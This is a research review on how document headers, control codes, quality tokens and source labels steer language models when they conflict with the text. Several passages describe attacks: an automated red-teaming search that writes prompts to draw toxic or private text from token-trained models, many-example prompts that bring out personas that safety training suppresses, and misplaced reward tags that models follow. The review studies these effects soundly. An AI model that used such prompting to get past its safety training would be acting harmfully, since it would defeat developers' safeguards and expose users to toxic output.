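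They then used probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read a fact from a network's internal activity, to identify which rules had produced the text. The probes did worse on models trained with headers, even though those models had seen the labels in training. After five tokens, the probes were close to chance on the models trained with three or five choices in the header, and clearly better on the model trained without headers. By 50 or 100 tokens, the gap had mostly disappeared.

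The last test was generation. The model received the first few tokens of a text, with a blank header, and wrote the rest. A program then checked whether the rules could have produced the whole string. It accepted any combination of the rule sets, so a text that failed was wrong under all 32 grammars. This table gives the share of texts that passed, by the length of the prompt:

| Choices in the training header | 1 token | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
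|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000 | 0.810 | 0.834 | 0.816 | 0.834 |
| First one | 0.200 | 0.802 | 0.820 | 0.884 | 0.860 |
| First three | 0.000 | 0.072 | 0.884 | 0.878 | 0.856 |
| All five | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.740 | 0.830 | 0.824 |

When prompted with five tokens, the model trained without headers wrote a valid text 81% of the time. The model trained with headers showing three choices did so 7% of the time, and the model whose headers showed all five never did. At ten tokens, the three-choice model had already overtaken the model trained without headers, and by 25 tokens the full-header model had caught up with the no-header model too. With longer prompts, partial headers helped modestly, but the full header never did clearly better than no header.

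I find it puzzling that two models predict real text equally well after five tokens, yet one then writes valid texts and the other never does. Higuchi and colleagues argue that header training makes a model worse at one part of prediction and better at another, leaving the average unchanged. But the two effects would have to cancel almost exactly at every position. Perhaps the generation test magnifies small differences, since a single illegal symbol makes the whole text invalid. The probe results are consistent with the generation test, so I am more inclined to believe the basic finding, but I wouldn't put much weight on the exact size of the drop at five tokens.

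### Inferring the header and using it

Their explanation splits prediction into two parts. Let x be the text so far, y the continuation and j the header. When the header is missing, a model that has learned to rely on headers can average over the possible headers, just as an ideal predictor averages over explanations:

p(y | x) = ∫ p(y | x, j) · p(j | x) dj

The factor p(j | x) represents inferring the header from the text, and p(y | x, j) represents using the header to predict what comes next, assuming the header is right. A model trained without headers has to infer the grammar directly from the text.

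Texts with headers are good training for p(y | x, j), because knowing the header makes the grammar much easier to work out. A model learns to infer j from x, or p(j | x), only from texts with blank headers, because otherwise the header already gives j. Texts with blank headers made up half of the training data in this experiment.

Suppose the first few words of the octopus page are slang, and a good reader would put the probability of "forum" at 90%. Suppose also that the next sentence is slangy 80% of the time on a forum and 2% of the time in an encyclopedia. The good reader then gives slang a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.02, or about 72%. A model that has learned both kinds of source just as well, but can't yet tell which one it is reading, gives each source 50% and slang 41%. After another few sentences, even a poor reader can tell that this is a forum, and from then on its predictions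 depend only on how well it has learned forums.

This explains the recovery at longer prompts. It may also explain why partial headers did best, since a model given three of the five choices must still infer the other two. It also fits the finding in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* that URLs helped with five examples in the prompt but hardly at all with none, although worked examples do more than lengthen a prompt.

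Fan and colleagues' results seem to contradict this finding. They tested whether probes could identify a document's topic, its quality, or which of 13 Guardian journalists had written it from a network's internal activity, and the model trained without headers did worst on all three. But the probes used the activity at the 100th token, or at the end of shorter documents, and the gap in the artificial language had mostly disappeared by that length. Together, the two studies suggest that header training weakens a model's inference from the first few words but does no harm, or even helps, once there is a paragraph to read.

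### Would such a model follow a wrong header?

These experiments don't show that models trained with headers are easy to mislead with a false one. The models were poor at inferring the source from a short text, so a false header could plausibly mislead them in the opening words of a document, where the text provides little evidence against it. But the poor inference appeared when the header was blank, and a model might treat a header that looks wrong quite differently from one that is missing.

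In these training sets, the header correctly recorded where the page came from, or was at least a label derived from the page. A model could therefore become very good at recognizing forum posts without ever learning to compare the header with the source it infers from the text, because doing so would never have improved a prediction.

None of these pretraining studies deliberately put the wrong header above a document. Gao and colleagues did try an unsuitable web address in prompts, but they put it above test questions, which didn't come from any particular website. In *MAPLE*, the header always matched the country the question was about. The artificial language would be ideal for testing such a mismatch. One could put one grammar's header above a text from another, count how many tokens the model takes to change its predictions, and compare that with the exact odds. With full headers, many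 such texts would be impossible under the grammar named in the header, and training doesn't determine what the model does in that case.

In the closest thing to a direct test, Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, finetuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in which the tag "(Reward: 5)" always stood next to the correct option. When they moved the tag to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97–100% of the time. With the tags removed, the same models still answered 72–78% of the questions correctly on average, so they often followed the tag on questions they could have answered correctly without it.

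Models followed a tag much more often when it had been more reliable in training, as the odds formula would predict. On a set of science questions, they followed a misplaced tag 5% of the time if it had been right in half of the training examples, and 95% of the time if it had always been right. However, these tags directly indicated the answer, and the model only had to produce one letter. A web address above an article narrows down the next word far less, so it probably has less influence on a model that can read the article.

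## What does a model write when the prompt contradicts its header?

The model usually writes what the prompt suggests. In the published tests, an opposing header changes a minority of continuations. The header has more effect when the model has trained on it heavily or when an experimenter amplifies it. Most of the tests lack a control that would isolate the header's effect, so their results are not precise to the number of decimal places reported.

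### Quiz questions under a forum's address

Gao and colleagues gave four sets of multiple-choice questions to their header-trained model with 1.6 billion parameters. Above the questions they put one of two real addresses: boards.4chan.org, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts, or www.factmonster.com, a trivia site. There were no worked examples, so the model had only the address and the question to go on. It got these percentages right:

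| Test | boards.4chan.org | No address | www.factmonster.com |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science (ARC-Easy) | 66.7 | 69.6 | 70.7 |
| Difficult science (ARC-Challenge) | 41.1 | 43.2 | 45.7 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 53.6 | 54.7 | 60.9 |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 47.8 | 48.4 | 52.4 |

The forum's address lowered all four scores by 0.6 to 2.9 points, and the trivia site's address raised all four by 1.1 to 6.2. With about 1,000 questions in a test, a change of a point or two could be chance, but chance is less likely to move all four scores in the same direction.

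The unsuitable address did little harm. The common-sense questions have five options each, so a model that predicted random answers from forum users would have scored about 20%. But the contradiction is mild, since people on forums do answer questions and often get them right. The scoring also misses many of an address's possible effects, because it only checks whether the model gives the right option a higher probability than the wrong ones. A model that would have replied with an insult can still get full marks.

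It isn't clear how much of this effect came from training with headers, because Gao and colleagues report these scores only for the header-trained model. In the version of the tests with five worked examples, they gave both models suitable invented addresses, and the ordinary model's average hardly changed. On the common-sense questions, though, www.quizsmart.com helped both models about equally, raising the header-trained model's score from 63.8 to 65.2 and the ordinary model's from 64.8 to 66.1. Some of the 6.2-point gain under factmonster.com might therefore appear in any model when the word "fact" is above the question.

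*URLs Help, Topics Guide* also reports small gains from suitable headers when the prompt includes five worked examples. The average over nine tests rose from 47.8 to 48.3 with URLs, from 46.7 to 47.5 with topic labels, and from 46.6 to 47.0 with quality scores, each in a model trained on that kind of header. The paper didn't test unsuitable headers.

Gao and colleagues' addresses also helped less when the prompt contained worked examples. The odds formula predicts this, because five questions with answers already show that the page is a quiz, and the address then adds little. But the two tests used different addresses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the examples.

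### Five stars above a negative sentence

An older experiment, in *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021), set up a much sharper contradiction. It compared methods for controlling whether a model's text is positive or negative. One of the methods was CTRL, the model that Keskar and colleagues trained with control codes. Its training data included Amazon reviews with their star ratings, so a user can ask for praise with the code "Reviews" and a rating of 5.0, or for a complaint with a rating of 1.0.

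Liu and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from web pages and had another model, GPT-2, continue each one 25 times. A classifier then marked every continuation as positive or negative. They kept 5,000 neutral prompts, which GPT-2 had continued positively about half the time, 2,500 negative prompts, which it had always continued negatively, and 2,500 positive prompts, which it had continued positively at least 24 times out of 25. They then ran CTRL on the neutral prompts with both ratings, and on the other prompts with the opposite rating. The percentages of positive continuations were:

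| | Negative prompts | Neutral prompts | Positive prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL, rating 5.0 | 18.9 | 61.8 | not reported |
| CTRL, rating 1.0 | not reported | 37.6 | 79.1 |
| GPT-2, no code | 0.0 | 50.0 | 99.1 |

When the rating and the prompt disagreed, the continuation matched the prompt about four times in five, whichever of the two was positive. With neutral prompts, the rating had a visible effect, but CTRL still wrote something negative under a five-star rating 38% of the time.

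The rating may have affected the opposed prompts as strongly as the neutral ones. On neutral prompts, changing it from 1.0 to 5.0 multiplied the odds of a positive continuation by 2.7 (from 0.60 to 1.62). If the two ratings are equally strong, each changes the odds by a factor of about 1.6 compared with no code. Applying the same factor to the opposed prompts suggests that CTRL without a code would have continued about 12% of the negative prompts positively, and that the five-star rating raised this to 19%. For the positive prompts, the one-star rating would have lowered the share of positive continuations from about 86% to 79%.

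So a header that moves a neutral prompt by 12 points moves a strongly worded one by only six or seven, because most of the probability is already on one side. This estimate is rough because Liu and colleagues don't report a run of CTRL without a code, and they chose the prompts based on GPT-2's continuations. Another model would probably continue them less uniformly even with no header, so we can't attribute all of the 18.9% to the rating.

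They blame CTRL's weak control on its training. CTRL had learned the ratings from product reviews, while the prompts came from ordinary web pages, so the header was wrong about the type of text as well as its sentiment. The way Keskar and colleagues inserted the codes may also have mattered. They cut the training data into pieces of 256 or 512 tokens and started every piece with its domain code, such as "Reviews". Other codes appeared only where they occurred in the data, so a piece from the middle of a long review could have had no rating.

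Liu and colleagues' own method applies much more pressure. They finetuned one copy of GPT-2 on about 4,000 positive film reviews and another on about 4,000 negative ones. At every token, they added the difference between the two copies' scores, multiplied by 3.2, to the scores of the original model:

score = original score + 3.2 · (positive copy's score − negative copy's score)

This is close to the formula that *URLs Help, Topics Guide* uses to exaggerate a header's effect, but it contrasts two models rather than one model with and without a header. The method made 94.5% of continuations positive on neutral prompts, but only 36.4% on negative ones. When the sign of the contrast was reversed, 64% of continuations of positive prompts were negative. Liu and colleagues suggest that it is easier to turn a positive text negative than the reverse.

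Using the positive copy alone scored best on negative prompts, at 43.8%, but it tended to steer every text toward films, and its output was much less fluent. Strong enough steering can override a prompt, but the result may no longer be a good continuation of it.

CTRL could also have measured how badly each prompt fitted its code. Keskar and colleagues show how to run the model in reverse, by calculating how probable a text is under every domain code and ranking the codes:

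p(code | text) ∝ p(text | code) · p(code)

The ranking gave every code the same starting probability, because the proportions in the training data favored the largest domains too heavily. It was very sensitive to small changes in the prompt. For "Global warming is a lie." the top two sources were Reddit's forums for unpopular opinions and conspiracies. Without the full stop, they were its forums for simple explanations and science, presumably because an unfinished sentence could still turn into a quotation or a rebuttal. A test of opposed codes could use these probabilities to sort prompts by how strongly they conflict with the header.

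### What the prompt leaves open

A continuation can follow both signals. Keskar and colleagues gave CTRL the code for Reddit's politics forum and a prompt that began in French, a combination they hadn't found in the training data. The model continued in the prompt's French but took the layout and subject from the header, writing a typical Reddit post with a title, a complaint about American immigration policy and a link.

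The network blended the two signals sensibly, even though the training data doesn't determine how an ideal predictor would respond to a combination that never occurs in it. This is only one example, and the model's developers chose it.

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* gives examples in which the prompt barely constrains the continuation. Its address-trained model continued "Paris is known for" under three addresses, with the header's influence turned up. Under reddit.com it produced chatty remarks about nightlife and cinema, and under nytimes.com it produced a list of four plain facts. Under the address of a medical news site, the header determined the topic so firmly that the model falsely credited Paris with the discovery of insulin and X-rays, which were discovered in Toronto and Würzburg.

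This is consistent with the ratings experiment. The words "Paris is known for" are about equally likely on all three sites, so they give no evidence against any of the headers, but a strongly negative opening already makes a positive continuation unlikely.

### A quality token before every sentence

CTRL's rating was a single code at the top of a text. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, labeled sentences individually. They trained small models (124 million parameters) on 3.3 billion tokens of text. An automatic scorer rated each sentence, and they put a special "good" or "bad" token in front of it based on the score. About 1% of the sentences had no token. They did this separately for offensive language, personal information such as addresses and phone numbers, and Python code that breaks the language's official style guide. For the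 code, they labeled each line instead of each sentence.

Given the "good" token and no prompt, the toxicity model wrote text with an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained on the same data without tokens. To test the token against conflicting prompts, another language model, InstructGPT, was used to write unfinished sentences that were likely to draw out bad text. The target model received the "good" token followed by one of these prompts, and wrote 512 continuations. The probability of the "bad" token was set to zero during generation so that the model couldn't relabel its own next sentence.

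In each of the attack's ten rounds, InstructGPT saw four of the more successful prompts so far and wrote 20 new ones. The continuations got worse with every round and had not leveled off by the tenth. But for offensive language and personal information, they were still up to ten times better than the ordinary model's.

This is the best result for a header in any of these tests, and there are good reasons to expect it. In training, the scorer had checked the sentence that followed each "good" token, so the token was far more reliable than a web address or a product rating. The token also came right before the sentence that the model had to finish. And many of the prompts didn't contradict the token, because they were unfinished sentences that could end harmlessly as well as offensively. But some of the most effective prompts in the search opened with an insult, which does contradict the token.

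We can't tell from this experiment how much the token contributed, because Korbak and colleagues compared a model trained with tokens to one trained without them, and the search produced different prompts for each. A direct test would give one model the same prompts after a "good" token, a "bad" token and no token.

They provide evidence that more training with a code makes it stronger. They took models that had already been through ordinary pretraining and introduced the tokens only for the last 50% or 10% of the data. On the personal-information task, a model that had seen the tokens throughout training needed ten rounds of attack to become as bad as a model that had seen them only late in training became after one round.

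### Buggy code and a request for correct code

Models respond to a conflict over quality, even though it is harder to see than an insult. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI finetuned on public code from GitHub. One of the paper's experiments tested whether mistakes in the prompt make Codex write worse code than it can.

The researchers wrote subtly wrong solutions to 30 programming problems. The bugs were common programming mistakes, such as counting one item too many, and the programs usually ran without an error but gave a wrong answer. Each prompt contained three solved problems, either all correct or all with such bugs, followed by a new problem for Codex. Some prompts also included a comment just before the new problem with the instruction to "write correct code even if the previous code contains bugs". The researchers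 ran the experiment on 158 problems and checked the answers with automatic tests.

Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the comment closed only a small part of the gap. Correct examples also gave better results than no examples, so the surrounding code worked as a label for both high and low quality.

The comment was closer to the new code than any of the bugs were, so being nearby isn't enough to make an instruction win. The "good" token had preceded an enormous number of good sentences, but Codex had probably seen few files in which such a comment separates bad code from good. The comment's mention of possible bugs is also some evidence that the file's author makes mistakes.

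The gap between buggy and correct examples grew with model size. A larger model is presumably better at detecting subtle mistakes and inferring what sort of programmer makes them, which gives the body more influence. The paper predicted that the problem would persist or get worse with further scaling. But the result may not apply to current coding assistants, because Codex was mostly a text predictor, while today's models are also trained heavily to follow instructions and write code that passes tests.

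As a possible remedy, the paper suggested labeling training code by quality and asking for the "high quality" label when using the model. Korbak and colleagues later tested a version of this with their style-guide tokens, but a program can follow the style guide and still give the wrong answer.

*Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) reports a much larger drop. It gave four models with 350 million to 6 billion parameters a task and a partly written solution. When the partial solution was sound, the models completed 41.1–54.9% of the programs correctly at the first attempt. When it contained a potential bug that a good programmer could have worked around, they completed only 0.5–3.1%. They did better with no partial solution, at 3.9–9.3%. The pattern was similar on a second set of problems.

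The paper found two kinds of failure that suggest the buggy code did not overwhelm the task description. Sometimes the model wrote the same completion as before, which no longer worked with the altered code. In other cases it may have detected the problem but failed to find a way around it. Neither failure requires the model to have inferred that a bad programmer wrote the file. Codex's gap is better evidence of that inference, because the bugs were in other problems and didn't prevent a correct answer.

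### How the balance changes as text accumulates

These tests all used a fixed amount of text, so they can't show how quickly a header loses influence. The best measurements come from Bigelow and colleagues, who filled prompts with a persona's answers, without headers.

They combined these prompts with activation steering, which changes a model's behavior from the inside. An experimenter records the network's internal activity on two contrasting sets of prompts, subtracts one average from the other, and adds the resulting vector to the activity while the model is working. Their formula for the log odds of the persona after N answers is, in slightly simplified notation:

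log odds = b + s + k · N^(1−α)

Here b stands for the model's starting odds, s for the effect of steering, k for the strength of each answer as evidence, and α for the rate at which further answers lose value. Steering adds to the starting odds. In the experiments, it moved the whole learning curve sideways, so the model needed fewer or more answers to switch. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the behavior of Llama 3.1 8B on data not used to fit the formula.

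A header might work like s, since an ideal predictor also adds a header's log odds to those of the text. If it does, the model switches from the header to the text when the log odds reach zero, which happens at:

N* = [−(b + s) / k]^(1/(1−α))

The exponent makes strong headers much harder to overcome. In the earlier example, with α at one half, it took 18 slangy sentences to overcome a header with odds of 99 to 1. A header with odds of 9,999 to 1 would take 71, compared with nine if every sentence counted fully. The stronger header's log odds are twice as large, so the text has to be four times as long. A real model might therefore follow a very reliable code for much longer than the ideal calculation suggests.

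The formula also predicts that a header's effect should be most visible near the switching point, where a small addition to the log odds can change most of the answers, and almost invisible far from it. This may be why CTRL's ratings seemed to have so little effect above the opposed prompts, which Liu and colleagues had chosen for being extreme. An experiment with prompts of increasing length would be much more informative than one with only neutral and extreme prompts.

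Bigelow and colleagues also had the model label sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative, using a prompt whose examples had the labels switched around, contrary to their ordinary meaning. The model again learned from the examples along a similar curve, so the pattern isn't limited to personas. Some of the personas were ones that safety training suppresses, and enough examples brought them out anyway. A long enough prompt can apparently override a default that a developer has trained into a model, just as it can override a header.

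The analogy may not fully hold, for several reasons. The experimenter sets a constant steering strength, whereas a model has to retrieve a header from further and further back as the text grows. The formula describes averages over many prompts, and steering stops having a predictable effect when the vector is very large. In at least one other model, steering had no clear effect on behavior. All the examples in a prompt also supported the same persona, while many sentences in real documents would fit under any header.

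What the model writes becomes part of the text it continues from, which can strengthen the influence of either the prompt or the header. If CTRL follows a gloomy prompt with a gloomy sentence, there is now twice as much gloomy text under the five-star rating. The opposite happened in the Caesar example from *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, where the text drifted toward the fashion header. A five-word prompt may control only the sentence it begins, and the header can guide the text after that.

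Repeating a header can keep it influential throughout a long text. Korbak and colleagues found that putting a token on every sentence or line worked substantially better than using one per document, as earlier work had done. Repetition keeps the label close to the next word, but it also makes the label more accurate, since a document with one offensive sentence may contain fifty harmless ones. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would have to vary only the distance between the label and the text, which none of these studies did.

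## When labelled passages disagree, do models follow the source or the text?

When two passages are equally good, models usually follow the one with the more official source. If the passages differ in quality, the source label still affects the choice, but the text probably matters more than some headline figures suggest. Models also usually choose a claim that appears twice over a better-sourced claim that appears once.

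A chatbot with web search constantly encounters passages that disagree. Its search system puts several passages in the prompt, often with their web addresses, and the model answers from them. When two contradict each other, the model has to pick one, combine them, or say that it can't tell.

### Two birth dates for one invented person

The most controlled evidence comes from Schuster and colleagues, who gave 13 open-weight models pairs of conflicting tables. In one prompt, a table attributed to the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights gives Sarah Kim's date of birth as October 15, 1986. A second table, marked "No source available", gives August 14, 1987, but is otherwise identical in content. The model must answer A or B. Kim and Silverbine Heights are fictional, so the model can't answer from parametric memory.

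The experiment used 7,440 such pairs, built from 373 invented people, buildings, products and other things. The two tables in each pair differ in one value. Exact dates differ by up to a year and most other numbers by up to 20%. For details such as professions, a language model suggested alternatives and one of the researchers checked them. Without source labels, the models chose the altered value 49–54% of the time, so the two versions were about equally plausible.

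The invented sources also included newspapers with typical American names and fictional locations, government agencies, private individuals, and social media users such as @GrantedMortal7505. Using invented sources separates the effect of source type from the reputation of any real outlet.

The measure of source preference is a difference between two probabilities:

preference = p(answer from table A | labels) − p(answer from table A | no labels)

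Suppose a model gives the 1986 date a probability of 60% when the tables have no labels, perhaps because it favors whichever table comes first. When the table with that date carries the registry's name and the other carries a social media user's name, the probability rises to 75%, so the preference for the registry is 15 points. With the tables in the opposite order, the probability of the same date might rise from 40% to 57%, or 17 points, which makes the average preference 16 points. Subtracting the unlabelled probability removes any preference for a particular date or position.

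It doesn't remove every effect of position. If a model already gives the first table 95%, a label can add at most five points. Models with a stronger position bias tended to show weaker source preferences, so Schuster and colleagues think their estimates are, if anything, too low.

Each model's preferences were consistent. If it favored one type of source over a second, and the second over a third, it also favored the first over the third. The models also largely agreed with each other. The researchers used a voting system to combine the models' rankings, which put government first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. The combined order stayed the same when they reworded the instructions or replaced the letters A and B with numbers.

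Every model also preferred a table with a source to one marked "No source available", but that phrase is itself a kind of negative label. When the researchers left the source blank and stopped mentioning sources in the instructions, almost all models still preferred tables attributed to institutions, though less strongly. The names of individuals had mixed effects.

### Popularity, personal traits and the option not to answer

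Models also responded to popularity. All 13 favored newspapers with a circulation of at least 25,000 over those with 5,000 or less, and social media users with at least 1,000 followers over those with fewer than 100. To check that the models weren't just choosing the bigger number, Schuster and colleagues relabelled the circulation figure as an "Article ID", and the preference disappeared.

Personal traits had little effect. Most models slightly favored women, older people and people with academic titles. They also slightly favored newspapers from the same place as the table's subject.

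These results come from a forced choice between two dates. When the dates are equally plausible and unlabelled, the right response is to decline. Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", and on unlabelled tables eight of the 13 models gave it less than 10% of the probability. The highest figure was 59%, for Qwen2.5 32B. Adding labels lowered that model's figure to 46%, as expected if labels provide a reason to choose, but raised Qwen2.5 14B's from 46% to 56%. The probability left for the two dates still varied with their sources, and 11 of the 13 models ranked the sources as before.

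A model that rarely abstains may still detect contradictions internally. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the activity of a single layer in each of 16 models. The classifier reliably identified whether the passages in the prompt were sufficient to answer a question, insufficient or contradictory, but the models still gave confident answers from contradictory passages.

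### Repetition outweighs the source

Schuster and colleagues then set one government source against social media users in three arrangements. The table shows how far each arrangement moved the models toward the users' claim, compared with a single user in a single table.

| Arrangement of the users' claim | Average shift, in points | Claim the models preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Two users named above one table | 6.2 | Government's |
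| One user, with the same table shown twice | 30.0 | User's |
| Two users, each with an identical table | 33.9 | Users' |

In these models, an extra copy from the same user had an effect of about 30 points, while a second user had an effect of about six. An ideal predictor would ignore the extra copy, because it adds no evidence. It would give some weight to the second user, unless that user had copied the first, and it wouldn't matter whether the two shared a table.

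Repetition also helped claims with no source. Most models followed an unattributed table shown twice rather than an attributed one shown once, although a label on the opposing table weakened the effect of repetition. People show a similar bias, called the illusory truth effect, when they rate a statement as more accurate because they have seen it before.

Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, reports a partial exception. When nothing in the prompt conflicted, models favored several paraphrases of one piece of evidence over several independent pieces. When the prompt contained an explicit contradiction, paraphrases swayed them much less, and they began to favor independent evidence. This resistance evidently has limits, because repetition still won with Schuster and colleagues' tables, which also contradict each other explicitly. It may matter that the tables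 contain only bare facts, with no argument or detail to make one more convincing.

Deleting duplicates before they reach the model would solve the problem in this experiment, but real documents rarely repeat each other word for word. Schuster and colleagues therefore tried to train the bias out of Gemma-3-4B, one of their smallest models. They kept a frozen copy of the original model as a teacher and trained a second copy, the student, to minimize:

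loss = 0.2 · D(teacher, no repetition ‖ student, no repetition) + 0.8 · D(teacher, no repetition ‖ student, repetition)

D measures how far the student's answer probabilities are from the teacher's. The larger term penalizes the student if seeing a table twice makes it answer differently from a teacher that saw the table once. The smaller term preserves the student's other source preferences. The student trained on 1,500 conflicts between newspapers and private individuals and was tested on government agencies and social media users, which it hadn't seen in training.

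This worked well when combined with a prompt about credibility. When a government source conflicted with a table that had no source, the shift caused by repetition fell 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.6. The model kept 72.5% of its preference for the government source, which fell from 29.6 points to 21.5. When the government source conflicted with social media users, the repetition effect fell from 33.2 points to 7.2, and the preference for the government source rose from 3.4 points to 9.1.

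In the original Gemma model, showing a claim twice had about ten times the effect of changing its source from a social media user to a government office. Schuster and colleagues don't know whether the remedy would work on ordinary prose or on other tasks.

### What equal content leaves out

Making the two tables equally plausible leaves the label as the only reason to prefer one. This is a sensitive test of whether labels matter and how models rank them, but it can't show how much better the text would have to be to overcome a bad label.

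As with CTRL's star ratings, a label shifts the probabilities most when the competing answers are otherwise equally likely. So a 15-point preference between equal tables doesn't mean the label will change 15% of answers in general.

The tables also don't test a conflict between a header and its own body, since a date of birth is equally believable whether the named source is a registry or a stranger. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking may also change with the topic. They cite a 1951 experiment in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, even though Oppenheimer is an individual and *Pravda* an institution.

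### Choosing among real news articles

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, used articles that differed in content as well as source. They collected coverage of 3,855 news events from AllSides, a site that presents left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles side by side. They asked 12 models to act as an editor and choose one of three articles to publish based on journalistic standards. Across runs, they hid the outlets' names, showed them, or swapped them between articles.

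Outlet names substantially affected the choices of most of the larger models. Showing the names increased the existing skew away from right-leaning articles. The models selected right-leaning articles more often when those articles carried the names of left-leaning or centrist outlets. The choices followed the outlet rankings that Khan and colleagues had measured separately, using pairs of stories with the same meaning. The smaller models chose more evenly among the outlets.

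These swaps come close to a true header conflict, because a right-leaning article is somewhat unlikely to appear under a left-leaning newspaper's name. The name still helped despite the mismatch. But many articles would look normal under either name, and Khan and colleagues didn't measure how badly each one fitted its new label.

The results also don't establish that models chose the outlet's name over better writing. All the articles came from established outlets, and nobody had scored their quality, so a model that followed the name may have sacrificed very little quality. The prompt also asked about journalistic standards, and an outlet's reputation is relevant evidence about those. Testing whether a reputable name can lead models to favor a badly sourced article requires articles of known quality.

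In at least one respect, the models used labels as an ideal predictor would, giving a label more influence when the source suited the text below it. In a separate test with research papers, they chose papers labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the subject was health, but only 19% when it was computer vision.

In other respects, these preferences depended on the exact wording of the label. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service to other sources 80% of the time when it saw the name, but 53% when it saw the handle @apfactcheck. A label that first appears in a prompt can influence a model only through what the model already associates with those words, unlike a header the model was trained on.

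It isn't clear how outlet names acquire these associations. Khan and colleagues counted how often each outlet appeared with the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten pretraining datasets, but the counts didn't explain the rankings. Fox News appeared often and ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared less often and ranked high. The counts include documents that criticize an outlet as well as those that praise it, so this is weak evidence against an origin in pretraining. Later training also matters. Llama-3.1-8B had strong preferences among news outlets, but a model DeepSeek trained from the same base on reasoning traces had very weak ones.

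### Worse items from preferred websites

In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) studied a more natural task with newer models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.7-Flash. Twelve models acted as search agents for people looking for products, places to stay or research papers. Each agent wrote a query, received up to ten live web results with a title, a short extract and a URL, and selected the ones worth showing to the user.

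To compare websites fairly, the researchers had another language model check whether each result met each requirement of the request, without showing it the site's name or address. This model agreed with human judges about as well as they agreed with each other. The researchers also rotated each list so that every result appeared once in every position. They then compared results that met exactly the same requirements and classified each website as preferred, dispreferred or neutral for each model. Ten of the 12 models preferred Booking.com, for instance, and half avoided Expedia.

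In some pairs, one item met every requirement that the other did, plus one more. Among cases where the agent selected exactly one of the two, the median rate of choosing the worse item was 68% when it came from a preferred website and the better item came from a dispreferred one. The median was 19% when both websites were neutral and 2% when the preferred and dispreferred websites were swapped.

Real websites differ in more than their names, so this result doesn't establish that the label outweighed the text two times out of three. The dispreferred shopping sources include YouTube, Facebook, Pinterest and Reddit. A Reddit thread can mention a waterproof blue jacket and so meet the requirements, but a shopper can't buy the jacket there. An agent that passes over the thread may be responding to the extract rather than the address.

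In one of two further experiments to isolate the label's effect, Song and colleagues replayed the same search results to 11 of the models with the addresses hidden and the site names masked in the text. Restoring this information raised the score of preferred sources by an average of 5.8 percentage points and lowered that of dispreferred sources by 5.9. In nine of the 11 models, more than 80% of the change came from the address alone. Some of the preference remained without the address.

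In the other experiment, they took pairs of items that met the same requirements, masked the site names in the text and swapped the addresses. Each item appeared under both a preferred and a dispreferred address, and in both positions. This table shows how much more often models chose an item with the preferred address, in percentage points:

| Model | Shopping | Places to stay | Research papers |
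|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 19.2 | 24.1 | 18.6 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 27.0 | 20.1 | 14.1 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 38.5 | 13.3 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 43.7 | 8.6 | 15.0 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 64.7 | 14.9 | 21.4 |

The difference was positive for all 12 models in all three areas, although a few of the results for places to stay could be due to chance. Since only the address changed, this is direct evidence that a source label affects selection. But like the one with the tables, this experiment used items that were about equally good.

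We can combine the two kinds of result to estimate how often a model would choose the worse item if it had a preferred address. In shopping, GPT-5.6-Luna chose the worse of two items from neutral websites 18% of the time (odds of 0.22). In the swap test, it chose the item with the preferred address 63% of the time (odds of 1.74). If the label and the text contribute independently, as in the odds formula, giving the worse item a preferred address should raise the rate of worse choices to about 28%. The measured rate was 92%. For Llama-4-Maverick, which responded most strongly to addresses in shopping, the same calculation gives 58%, and the measured rate was 91%.

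These estimates are rough because the two tests used different prompts and different pairs, but they suggest that much of the headline effect comes from other differences between the pages. Measuring the label's share properly would require swapping the addresses on pairs in which one item is known to be worse.

### Why a label influences the choice

Models may prefer certain websites partly because they apply a correct lesson too widely. Among the 20 most frequent websites for each model, those whose items met more requirements on average tended to get higher preference scores, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.78. If a model learned the same pattern in training, the address became useful evidence about the item. An ideal predictor would use this evidence only for what the text leaves open.

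Song and colleagues showed that training can create such a preference where none existed. They invented pairs of shops, with names like Kelto and Varnis, and trained three small models on 5,000 choices between a better product and a worse one. One shop's name appeared on the better product 80% of the time. When the trained models then chose between products that met the same requirements, they picked that shop 70–75% of the time. They picked it 25–29% of the time if its name had been on the better product in only 20% of the training choices, and about 50% of the time if it had been on the better product in half of them. Training with an even split also nearly removed an existing preference for Amazon over other shops.

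Missing information makes labels more influential. When a request set a price limit and the extracts gave no price, some agents reasoned that their preferred website usually had low prices. When the researchers added the same acceptable price to both products, all five models tested chose the preferred website's product less often, by 3 to 28 percentage points. But Qwen3.5-27B still chose it about 94% of the time, so missing prices explain only part of the preference, at least in that model.

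### Instructions to ignore the source

Telling a model to disregard a label has little effect. Khan and colleagues told their news editors, "Do not be swayed by your preconceived notions about certain news sources", and to focus on the article's quality. The skew hardly changed, and in some cases it grew. Song and colleagues told shopping agents that the website's address had no relation to the product's price, but this changed their selections by less than two percentage points. Schuster and colleagues told models to assess the credibility of the sources and not to let simple repetition influence them. This weakened the effect of repetition, but in most cases not enough to restore the original ranking of sources.

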